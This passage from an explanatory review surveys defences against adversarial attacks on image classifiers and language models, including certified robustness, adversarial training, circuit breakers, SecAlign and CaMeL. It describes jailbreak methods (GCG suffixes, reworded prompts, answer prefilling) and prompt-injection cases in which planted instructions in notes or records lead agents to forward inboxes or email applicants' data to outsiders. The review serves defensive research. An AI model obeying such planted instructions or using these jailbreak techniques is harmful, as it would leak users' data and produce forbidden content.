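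The proof finds the network that is easiest to attack among all those that label 90% of the noisy copies "cat". This network has a flat boundary between cats and dogs, at right angles to the attacker's change. If the attacker moves the image a distance d towards that boundary, the share of noisy copies labelled "cat" falls to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With σ = 0.5, the share is 75% at a distance of 0.3 and 50% at 0.64. For any other network that starts at 90%, the share is at least as high at the same distance. The proof assumes nothing about how the network works, so the method can protect very large networks.

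A distance of 0.64 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values. Within that limit, an attacker could change one value by 163 levels out of 255, 100 values by 16 levels each, or all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photograph by less than half a level each. The usual ImageNet test for adversarially trained networks allows a change of 4 levels in every value, which is a distance of about 6.1, so the proof covers much smaller changes than that test does.

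The system also has to estimate p_A by running the network many times. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.23 with the same noise. Proving a larger radius at that confidence would require more copies or more noise, but more noise makes images harder to classify, as Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show.

| Certified distance | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
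|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no change up to the stated distance would alter the label. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) states that, compared with adversarially trained networks, defences with such proofs still often take much longer to classify an image or do worse under actual attacks.

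### Progress since 2018

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests hardened image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, when the attacks can change each colour value by up to 8 levels, robust accuracy has risen from 44% to almost 74%.

| Year | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Trained without attacks | 94.8% | 0% |
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
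| 2019 | Added unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network, added photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | Added 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Added 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs rose along with robustness, so the two do not always trade off. Much of the gain came from additional training images, most recently ones made by image generators.

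These scores have also held up fairly well under stronger testing, which lowered robust accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points at most for plain adversarially trained networks near the top. Additions to such networks have held up less well. One of them, MeanSparse, raised the 2024 network's score to 75.3% on the standard attacks, but an attack adapted to it lowered the score to 73.1%, below the network's score without MeanSparse.

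The 2024 network came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a study of how robustness grows with network size and the amount of training data. The researchers trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They fitted curves to the results and found that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of computing spent on it. A network less than a third its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, did about a point better.

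From the same curves, the researchers predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That is around a billion times the computation used for the record network. Adversarial training needs so much computation partly because the program has to attack every image before learning from it, so each training step takes about nine times as much as an ordinary one.

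Part of the shortfall comes from flaws in the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked photographs that the best network got wrong, and they also did badly on many of them. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the researchers judged 727 of these photographs invalid because the attack had left no clear object or had produced a recognisable picture of something else. Assuming people would correctly label every photograph that the network got right, average human accuracy on the full test would be about 90%. Leaving out the invalid photographs raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Only three people were tested, but their results suggest that a perfect score is impossible on this test and that the network is still well behind people.

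In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the 2024 network as first on the leaderboard. Later work has improved ordinary accuracy more than the robustness record. Huang and colleagues used an image generator to guide a classifier's training as well as to supply training images. Such a generator learns to remove noise from pictures and, in the process, develops an internal description of what they contain. The researchers trained the classifier so that its description of an attacked photograph resembled the generator's description of the original. This raised their best network's accuracy from 94.4% to 95.1% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and from 71.3% to 72.0% on attacked ones. On ImageNet, where the test allows changes of 4 levels, the method raised one network's robust accuracy from 54.3% to 56.4%.

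Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer an explanation for the slow progress. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network classified the result as, for example, a cat with more than 90% confidence. They collected many such images and measured how many independent ways the images varied. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the images that an ordinary network classified as cats varied in about 3,060 dimensions. Real photographs of cats varied in only about 20. If the network's "cats" fill nearly the whole space of possible images, any photograph of a dog is close to one of them, and an attacker needs only a small change to reach it.

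Among 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range of images. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that narrowing the range would make a network robust. Even the most robust networks accepted far more images than people would, and many of those images look like noise. A network that withstands small changes to photographs of cats may therefore still assign high confidence to images that show nothing.

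### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on hardened networks usually report ordinary and robust accuracy but not how well the network would have done without hardening. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made this comparison for 186 networks from the leaderboard. The hardened networks lost an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet compared with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, they lost 17.5 points, or 14 when Bunzel counted only exact matches in design.

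These averages include old and weak networks. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged 93.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design rather than hardening. But a builder choosing a system may care most about the best available alternative, and the robust networks' average error rate of 6.3% is more than 12 times the best classifier's 0.5%.

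Whether hardening is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered photographs depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose every mistake does equal harm, the best ordinary classifier gets every attacked photograph wrong, and the 2024 record network gets 73.7% of them right. The hardened network then makes fewer mistakes only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the photographs. Most hospitals would face fewer attacks than that, so the hardened network would do them more harm than good. A filter for forbidden images may face more. Where one successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, hardening is worthwhile even if attacks are much rarer.

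### Training language models to resist jailbreaks

Adversarial training is much harder with text than with images. Words can't be changed by small amounts as colour values can, so a program has to search through possible wordings. One common attack, GCG, looks for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a forbidden request when added to the end of it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 rounds of 512 queries each to produce a 20-token string. PGD needs seven to ten steps per image. Developers of language models therefore tend to train against attacks that they have collected or can produce with little computation.

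Zou and colleagues proposed training on harmful answers instead of attacks. They reasoned that the model must represent harmful content internally to write it, however a user words the jailbreak. Their method, called circuit breakers, changes those representations so that the model cannot continue with a harmful answer.

The training uses two collections of text, one of harmful answers and the other of ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals. For each harmful answer, the program compares the activations of the model in training with those of a frozen copy of the original. It calculates the cosine of the angle between the two sets of activations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and training pushes this value towards 0. For the ordinary conversations, training keeps the activations close to the original's. After training, if a jailbreak gets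 the model to start a harmful answer, the answer tends to turn into a refusal or nonsense.

For models that already refuse most harmful requests, the researchers left the requests out of the harmful examples and kept only the answers. Otherwise the request would trigger a refusal, and the program would have no harmful activations to redirect.

Zou and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The first had ordinary safety training, the second had adversarial training against GCG, and the third added circuit breakers to the first. The table gives the attack success rate for each.

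| Attack | Safety training | Adversarial training | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added string of characters (GCG) | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Request reworded by another model (PAIR) | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

Adversarial training did best against the attack used in training and gave little protection against rewording. It also reduced the model's conversation score from 7.6 to 6.0 out of 10, while circuit breakers reduced it only to 7.5. For Llama-3-8B, another small model, circuit breakers reduced the attacks' average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. The attacks in these tests were new to the model, but the attackers had designed them before circuit breakers existed.

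### Separating instructions from data

A language model receives everything as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in an email for a request from its user. StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, puts trusted instructions and untrusted material in separate, marked parts of the input. Software adds the markers and keeps fake ones out of the untrusted material. The developer trains the model to follow only the instructions in the trusted part.

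*SecAlign* (2024) introduced a widely used way of doing that training. Suppose the user asks for a recipe for a dish named in a file, and the file reads "Omelette", followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The program gives the model two possible answers, a recipe and a history of yoga, and trains it to prefer the recipe. It uses this loss:

−log σ( β × [ log(new chance of recipe ÷ old chance) − log(new chance of yoga answer ÷ old chance) ] )

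The old chances come from a frozen copy of the model. β controls how strongly the program enforces the preference, and σ here is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the recipe becomes more likely, relative to the yoga answer, than it was at the start. Comparing with the frozen copy discourages other changes in the model's behaviour.

A flaw in the method appeared when researchers applied it to larger models working as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found that the training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the file, so the model could do well in training by ignoring whatever instruction came last. In many agent tasks, the last instruction is the user's own request. One such model returned an empty answer when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and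 adjust a rent payment.

Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the beginning. They also replaced the sample answers, which an older model had written, with answers from the model they were training, so that it would not have to learn another model's style. They tested these changes on Llama-3.3-70B with AgentDojo, in which an agent handles tasks such as email and banking. Without an attack, the version trained with planted instructions only at the end completed 15.5% of tasks, the original model completed 59.8%, and the corrected version completed 84.5%.

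| Llama-3.3-70B | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| Planted instructions at the end only | 15.5% | 0% |
| Planted instructions at either end | 84.5% | 1.9% |

The 0% in the second row is weak evidence of a good defense, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to hijack. On InjecAgent, another test of attacks on agents, the corrected version reduced the attack success rate from 53.8% to 0.5%. The training examples were general questions and instructions, with no agent tasks among them, so the protection carried over to a type of work that was not in the training data.

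Chen and colleagues also trained on answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, which gave an attack success rate of 28.5% on InjecAgent. They attribute the difference to style, since training has less to change when the preferred answers already resemble the model's own.

They released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights for commercial use. A company can run either on its own computers, with the protection built in and no added computation. Advocates of hardening claim this as its practical advantage against prompt injection.

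### Reasoning before answering

Developers can also train a model to reason about its rules before it answers, as OpenAI does with a method it calls deliberative alignment. The model receives a request and the relevant rules, then writes out its reasoning about how they apply. Another model grades the results, and the developers train the model on the best ones with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall and apply them unaided. A model that works through what its answer would contain may recognise a request for a dangerous recipe even when it is disguised as part of a story.

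Longer reasoning can help even when the model has had no training against the attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini spend more computation on reasoning before they answered. In many tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer. More reasoning did not help in some settings, and the researchers also described new attacks aimed at the reasoning.

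An operator can make a model more robust on risky tasks without retraining it, by having it reason for longer. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits from longer reasoning in smaller open models, such as Qwen3. But the benefit depended on keeping the reasoning hidden. If an attacker could read it, longer reasoning made the models consistently less robust. One likely reason is that a long chain of reasoning has more places where forbidden information can appear, even if the final answer is a refusal.

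Reasoning also works better in a model that developers have already hardened. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation at answer time added more robustness when the model was already more robust, and that differences in model size did not explain the result. The paper proposes that a model can apply its rules to an attacked input only if the input resembles something from its training. Even light training on attacked data therefore made later reasoning more effective, so reasoning works better as an addition to hardening than as a replacement for it.

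### Attacks outside the training

Hardening protects against the attacks that the builder had in mind. A network trained to withstand small changes to every pixel may fail if the attacker makes large changes to a few pixels instead. In tests on ten networks, *Auto-ART* (2026) found that robust accuracy against the worst of several types of change was 23.5 points lower on average. The size of the change also matters. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier did well against changes up to the size used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they were slightly larger. In language models, SecAlign protects against prompt injection but not jailbreaks, as its developers acknowledge.

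Advocates of hardening reply that a stated limit is better than an unstated one, because a builder can see what the defence leaves out. Builders can also widen the set of allowed changes and train on several types at once, though a wider set makes the problem harder for the network. This answer is fair for a factory camera, where the builder may know how an attacker could interfere, but weaker for a public chatbot, whose users can type anything.

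Training on a fixed set of attacks is a more serious weakness. The image networks trained on single-step attacks, the Mistral model trained on GCG and the agents that learned to ignore the last instruction all did well against the attacks used in training, but each had learned something narrower than its developers intended. Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign also did much worse than in their original tests when Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence.

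One remedy is to generate new attacks against the current model at every training step, as adversarial training does with images. *SecAlign* suggests this as an extension, and the main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to search for attacks in text. That obstacle should shrink as computing gets cheaper and attack methods improve, although attackers will benefit from the same progress. Circuit breakers are another option, since it may be easier to list all the forbidden outputs than all the possible attacks. But the training still uses examples of harmful answers, and an attacker can look for harmful answers that resemble none of them.

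*SecAlign* does not present its method as a standalone solution, and Chen and colleagues call theirs an initial step. They suggest combining a hardened model with detectors, filters and limits on what an agent may do.

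## The case for combining both and limiting the damage

Advocates of combining defences would harden the model, put detectors around it, and restrict what the system can do if an attack gets past both. They assume that any one of these measures will fail at some point, as a bank does when it locks its doors, fits an alarm and keeps little cash in the tills.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a detector misses 10% of attacks and the hardened model behind it fails on 10%. If the two fail independently, the model fails on a tenth of the attacks that the detector misses, so only 1% of all attacks succeed. If the model fails on exactly the attacks that the detector misses, 10% succeed and the model's hardening adds no protection. Most real systems probably lie in between. If the model fails on half of the missed attacks, 5% succeed. The builder therefore needs to measure how often the model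 fails on attacks that the detector misses, which can't be learned by testing each defence separately.

Even independent layers do not stop a persistent attacker. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt needs ten attempts on average, and one with a 1% chance needs 100. The extra failures help the defender if the operator notices them and closes the account. An attacker who can make 500 attempts unnoticed, each with an independent 1% chance, still has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

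Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. Two detectors that each flag 5% of ordinary inputs will together flag between 5% and 10%. Independence is a drawback here because if the detectors' false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 9.75%, close to the maximum.

### Whether the same attacks get through

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors of altered photographs, each from a different team, and rejected a CIFAR-10 photograph if any of the three flagged it. They then attacked the classifier and detectors together, searching for a change that produced a wrong label while keeping all three suspicion scores below the alarm level.

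Fooling the classifier took a change of 0.11 without detectors and 0.18 with all three, on the same distance scale as the guarantees from randomised smoothing. Spread evenly over the photograph, even the larger change is less than one level out of 255 for each colour value, which nobody would see.

The detectors shared many weaknesses. Images made to pass one detector also passed another between 18% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair. One detector, which checked whether the network's internal description of an image was typical, missed 96% and 92% of the images made to pass the other two, so it added almost nothing to either. Images made to pass that detector, however, passed the others only about a fifth of the time.

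He and colleagues also beat a defence that combined two complementary parts, one to remove small changes to many pixels and the other to remove large changes to a few. Fooling the pair took changes 23% larger than fooling the stronger part alone on handwritten digits, but smaller changes on CIFAR-10. All these defences were weak to begin with, and the attackers knew every detail of them, so the results may not carry over to layered defences built from stronger parts.

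*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports a more recent test on language models. The system puts the user's message between markers, instructs the model to treat everything inside them as data, and adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations. After the model answers, the same model checks the answer in a new conversation, and the system substitutes a refusal if the model classifies the answer as harmful. The system doesn't retrain the model, so the test covers layers that are easy to add rather than hardening in the full sense.

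The attacker was another language model. It had ten attempts to elicit each of 300 forbidden behaviours and revised its prompt after each failure. The table compares its success rate with that of a fixed set of prompts, each tried once.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompts | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompts | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
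| Reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Markers only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Markers, reminder and output check | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered system did best in every column, although its lead over the reminder alone on Llama could be due to chance. It was still far from secure on Qwen. In a sample of 100 behaviours, the fixed prompts beat it on 11, an attacker that could try again without seeing the replies beat it on 41, and an attacker that could read the replies beat it on 48. Most of the attacker's gain therefore came from retrying rather than from learning from the replies.

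These figures also allow a rough test of whether the markers and the reminder fail independently. On Qwen, 34.0% of the fixed prompts succeeded with neither defense. The markers let through 60% of those, and the reminder let through 69%. If the two failed independently, using both would let through about 14% of all the fixed prompts (60% of 69% of 34.0%). If every prompt that got past the markers also got past the reminder, the figure would be 20.3%, the same as for the markers alone. The actual figure was 18.3%, which is closer to complete overlap than to independence.

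Adding the output check cut that 18.3% to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues explain that the markers and the reminder fail together because both are instructions that an attacker's prompt can make the model ignore. The output check runs in a conversation without that prompt. Anthropic's output classifier likewise stopped most of the recorded attacks that got past its input classifier in 2025.

Under repeated attack, the markers and the reminder failed on the same behaviours only somewhat more often than chance would predict. The attacker beat the reminder on 73% of the behaviours on which it beat the markers. If the failures were independent, that figure would be about 60%, because the attacker beat the reminder on 60.3% of all behaviours.

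The order of the layers also matters. In an earlier version of the system, a classifier judged each prompt first, and only suspicious prompts received the other protection. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's two-stage cascade also saves computation by running its stronger classifier only on what the first stage escalates, so the stronger classifier never examines attacks that the first stage misses.

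A small test in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) is more encouraging. Munirathinam, who develops an open-source set of prompt-injection detectors, adapted attacks to one that looks for sudden changes in writing style. Keeping the attacks short reduced that detector's detection rate from 100% to zero, but the full set caught all 20 of the same attacks. That result is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%, and the attacks targeted only one detector, whereas He et al. attacked all their detectors at once.

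Layers of defense therefore make attacks harder, especially when they work at different points and use different information. Multiplying their individual miss rates, however, does not give a reliable estimate of how often an attack will get past all of them.

### Planning for a fooled model

Some engineers conclude that builders should assume an attack will eventually get through and limit the damage it can do. Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a detector catching 99% of attacks is not good enough for security, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

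Suppose a payment assistant obeys 1% of planted instructions and can send up to €10,000 without approval. Each attack then costs its user up to €100 on average. Lowering the limit to €100 reduces this to €1, as would improving the model so that it obeys only 0.01% of planted instructions. The limit also works against tricks nobody has thought of yet, because ordinary software enforces it. It has to apply to the total sent over some period, or the attacker will repeat the payment.

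The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a similar position in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of the agency's technical directors, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

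The post recommends designing systems around safeguards that do not depend on a language model, and accepting that some risk will remain. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. One simple rule is that a model reading an outsider's text should have no more power than the builder would give that outsider, so an assistant that reads email from strangers could not move money. The post still recommends marking untrusted text and watching for failed tool calls, since these failures may reveal an attacker practising.

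### CaMeL on one email

CaMeL applies this thinking to assistants that use tools. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google and ETH Zurich. In one of their examples, which Willison reproduces, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document.

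Suppose an attacker has added an instruction to the notes, such as one to forward the user's inbox. An ordinary assistant might obey it. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is conventional software.

| Step | What carries it out | What it works from |
|---|---|---|
| Write a plan as a short program | Planning model | The user's request and descriptions of the tools |
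| Open the meeting notes | Interpreter | The plan |
| Extract Bob's address and the document's name | Reading model, which has no tools | The notes |
| Fetch the document | Interpreter | The extracted name |
| Check permissions, then send | Interpreter | The document, the address and their tags |

The planning model never reads the notes, so the planted line cannot add a step to the plan. The reading model does read the line, which may make its output wrong, but it can only return a value, such as an email address, for the interpreter to store.

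Willison proposed this division into two models in 2023. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that the planted line could still make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant would then follow a good plan but send the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes the gap with tags, which security engineers call capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the tags on each value as recording where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its tags, so an address extracted from the untrusted notes also counts as untrusted. Before the interpreter sends the document, it checks the tags against a rule. The rule might allow the document to go only to people who already have permission to read it, or to addresses the user has approved. A stranger's address fails the check, and the interpreter blocks the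 message or asks the user.

Simpler restrictions, such as sandboxes, are less precise than CaMeL. A sandbox limits which programs and connections an agent may use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks each message separately, based on where its contents came from.

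The protection has limits even on this task. If the planted line substitutes the name of another document Bob is allowed to read, every check passes and Bob gets the wrong document. Somebody also has to write and update the rules. Strict rules make the assistant ask for approval often, and Willison warns that people who face constant requests start approving everything.

CaMeL also applies its rules to one tool call at a time, so a plan may run for a long time before a rule stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues added software that checks the whole plan before any step runs. For example, if a company requires approval before its security assistant disconnects a computer from the network, and the plan omits that approval, the software prompts the planning model to add it.

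### How many tasks CaMeL still completes

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task performance vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a test of email, banking and similar tasks, with comparable task performance. Later tests found larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, reports a run in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival.

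In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models against an automated attacker that revised its planted instructions. At most 1.8% of attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only roughly a quarter to a half of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the five models, completed 70% of them without a defence.

Most of the failures occur because the agent plans before reading. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks in which the agent has to react to something it finds on the way, such as a checkout page that asks it to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison, whereas GPT-4o without a defence completed 53%. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, so AgentDojo understates the problem. Meta-SecAlign, the model hardened against prompt injection, completed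 55% of the new tasks, and attacks of a fixed style succeeded against it 9.0% of the time. For open-ended work, a hardened model with looser restrictions may therefore be the only usable choice.

Stronger models lose less performance under CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested it on industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A stronger model is probably better at writing a plan that allows for what it might find.

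The same work found a gap in the guarantee. In one experiment with three agents, all running CaMeL correctly, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent passed the summary to a third agent that sends messages. The third agent's planning model received the summary as part of its own instructions and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

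Such attacks were rare in a broader test, where the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Peters-Gill and colleagues reduced the rate to zero by making agents send each other instructions and data separately. On the maintenance tasks, the separation lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average.

### Where restriction cannot help

A plan can restrict an assistant only if the user's request determines roughly what the assistant should do. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at a certain web address. The list is untrusted text, and the user wants the agent to obey it. For such requests, two of the restrictive systems they tested often permitted only tools that read information, which kept attackers out but left the to-do list undone. This loss of function is partly deliberate. *Design Patterns for Securing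 LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) quotes researchers from several companies and universities who propose restrictions on agents that "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

Limits on tools also don't prevent damage that comes from what the user reads. If a planted line in a report leads the reading model to write a false summary, the user may act on it even though the assistant has called no forbidden tool. Similarly, a hospital can stop a classifier from ordering treatment, but the classifier's wrong reading of an altered X-ray can still mislead the radiologist.

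In a jailbreak, the harm lies entirely in the answer. The user is the attacker, so there is no trusted request to plan from, and Bayoumi and colleagues note that there is no separate untrusted text to isolate either. A chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent may have used no tools. The developer can train the model not to give the explanation, or detect and block it, but cannot make it harmless once the user has read it.

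## Is an attack easier to detect than to withstand?

When a builder cannot limit the damage an attack would do, the system has to detect the attack or withstand it. Many people assume that detecting is easier, because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong, without working out the correct answer. Similarly, a bank clerk can see that someone has altered the amount on a cheque without being able to read the original figure.

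Theorists have proved that the answer depends on the kind of attack. If the attacker can make only small changes, a detector can cope with changes about twice as large as a classifier can, and any further advantage has to come from computing speed. If the attacker can send anything at all, only a system that may abstain can limit its errors. On some artificial tasks, a system can withstand attacks that it cannot detect.

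### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr compares systems by their robust risk at a distance e, the share of ordinary inputs on which an attack can succeed by changing the input by e or less. As in his measure of robust accuracy, a system that can abstain must label the original input correctly but may reject an altered one without penalty.

Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector that has a given robust risk at distance e can build a classifier whose robust risk at distance e/2 is no higher. Suppose, for example, that every ordinary input of class A lies at 0 on a line and every ordinary input of class B at 10. A detector answers A within 1 of 0, answers B within 1 of 10, and rejects everything else. If an attacker can move an input by up to 8, an input that starts at 0 can't reach 9, where the detector begins to answer B, so the detector either answers A or rejects. The same reasoning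 applies to inputs that start at 10, so the detector is robust at distance 8.

The new classifier has to answer every time, but its attacker can move an input by only 4. The classifier copies the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches every point within 4 of it for one that the detector labels, and gives that label. Suppose the attacker moves an input from 0 to 4. The detector rejects it, so the classifier searches from 0 to 8. In that range, the detector labels the points between 0 and 1 as A and no points as B, so the classifier correctly answers A.

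The general proof has the same two steps. First, the search always finds an input that the detector labels, because the original is such an input and lies within e/2 of the altered one. Second, any input the search finds is at most e/2 + e/2 = e from the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance. The proof works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

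The detector has an advantage in this example. An attacker who can move inputs by 5 can move an input from either class to the point halfway between them. No classifier can label that point correctly for both classes, but a detector can reject it. Error-correcting codes can also detect more errors than they can correct. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. If two flips turn 000 into 011, the receiver can tell that something went wrong, but would correct it to 111, which is closer to 011 than 000 is.

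The construction also works in reverse. For example, a classifier that answers A below 5 and B from 5 upwards is robust at distance 4. A detector built from it answers only if the classifier gives the same label to every point within 4 of the input, and otherwise rejects the input. This detector answers A below 1 and B from 9 upwards, and is robust at distance 8.

This direction can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the detector rejects those too close to the classifier's boundary. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs equals the classifier's accuracy under attack. For example, the record CIFAR-10 network of 2024 would become a detector that tolerates changes of 16 levels instead of 8, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs would fall from 93.7% to 73.7%.

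### What the slow search leaves open

Nobody could run these searches on real images. If an attacker can raise or lower each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 4 levels, each value has nine possibilities, so there are about 10^2931 images to check. Detection could therefore still be easier in practice, if there are fast detectors whose robustness only a classifier too slow to use could match.

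Tramèr doubts this for images, because a lack of training data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation does. Adversarial training can already make networks classify every attacked training photograph in CIFAR-10 correctly, but they still fail on new ones. The slow classifier learns from no more examples than the detector did, and uses its extra computation only when classifying. It would be a surprising discovery about images if this made it far more robust than every known classifier.

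This argument is plausible but unproven. Data and computation have also become harder to separate since 2022, because the most robust networks train on hundreds of millions of images that other networks generated.

### Checking fourteen published detectors

Readers can use the theorem to check claims about detectors. If a detector has 75% robust accuracy at distance 2.9, then a slow classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at distance 1.45. If the best known classifier gets 30% at that distance, the 75% reported for the detector is either an overestimate or implies a breakthrough in classification.

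Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Many papers gave only separate error rates, so he added them to get an upper bound on robust risk. One detector's paper reported a 5% error rate on ordinary photographs, up to 19% of attacks missed and false alarms on up to 20% of ordinary inputs. These add up to 44%, so the implied robust accuracy is at least 56%. The table shows some of the results. Distances are on the scale used for randomised smoothing, and levels are the largest change to any colour value.

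| Images | Change the detector tolerates | Detector's robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Distance 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 levels | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 10 levels | 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, with proof | 8 levels | 37% | 39% |
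| CIFAR-10, with proof | 16 levels | 32% | 33% |

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any known in 2022. Classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to match all of these claims. The detector claimed to tolerate 20 levels implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10 levels, while the 2024 record network reaches 73.7% at only 8 levels.

One claim about handwritten digits could not have been right, because it covered changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large could have replaced a 3 with an 8. Most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and later attackers broke several of the detectors.

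Unlike the other figures, those in the last two rows are mathematically proven, so weak testing cannot have inflated them. In these rows, detectors and classifiers match Tramèr's prediction to within 2 percentage points. This is the best evidence that detection has a twofold advantage and no more, though it comes from one pair of methods on one set of photographs. Tramèr adds that the comparison means less for proven defences, because a program with unlimited computation could prove robustness by checking every possible change to an input.

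### Unlimited attacks

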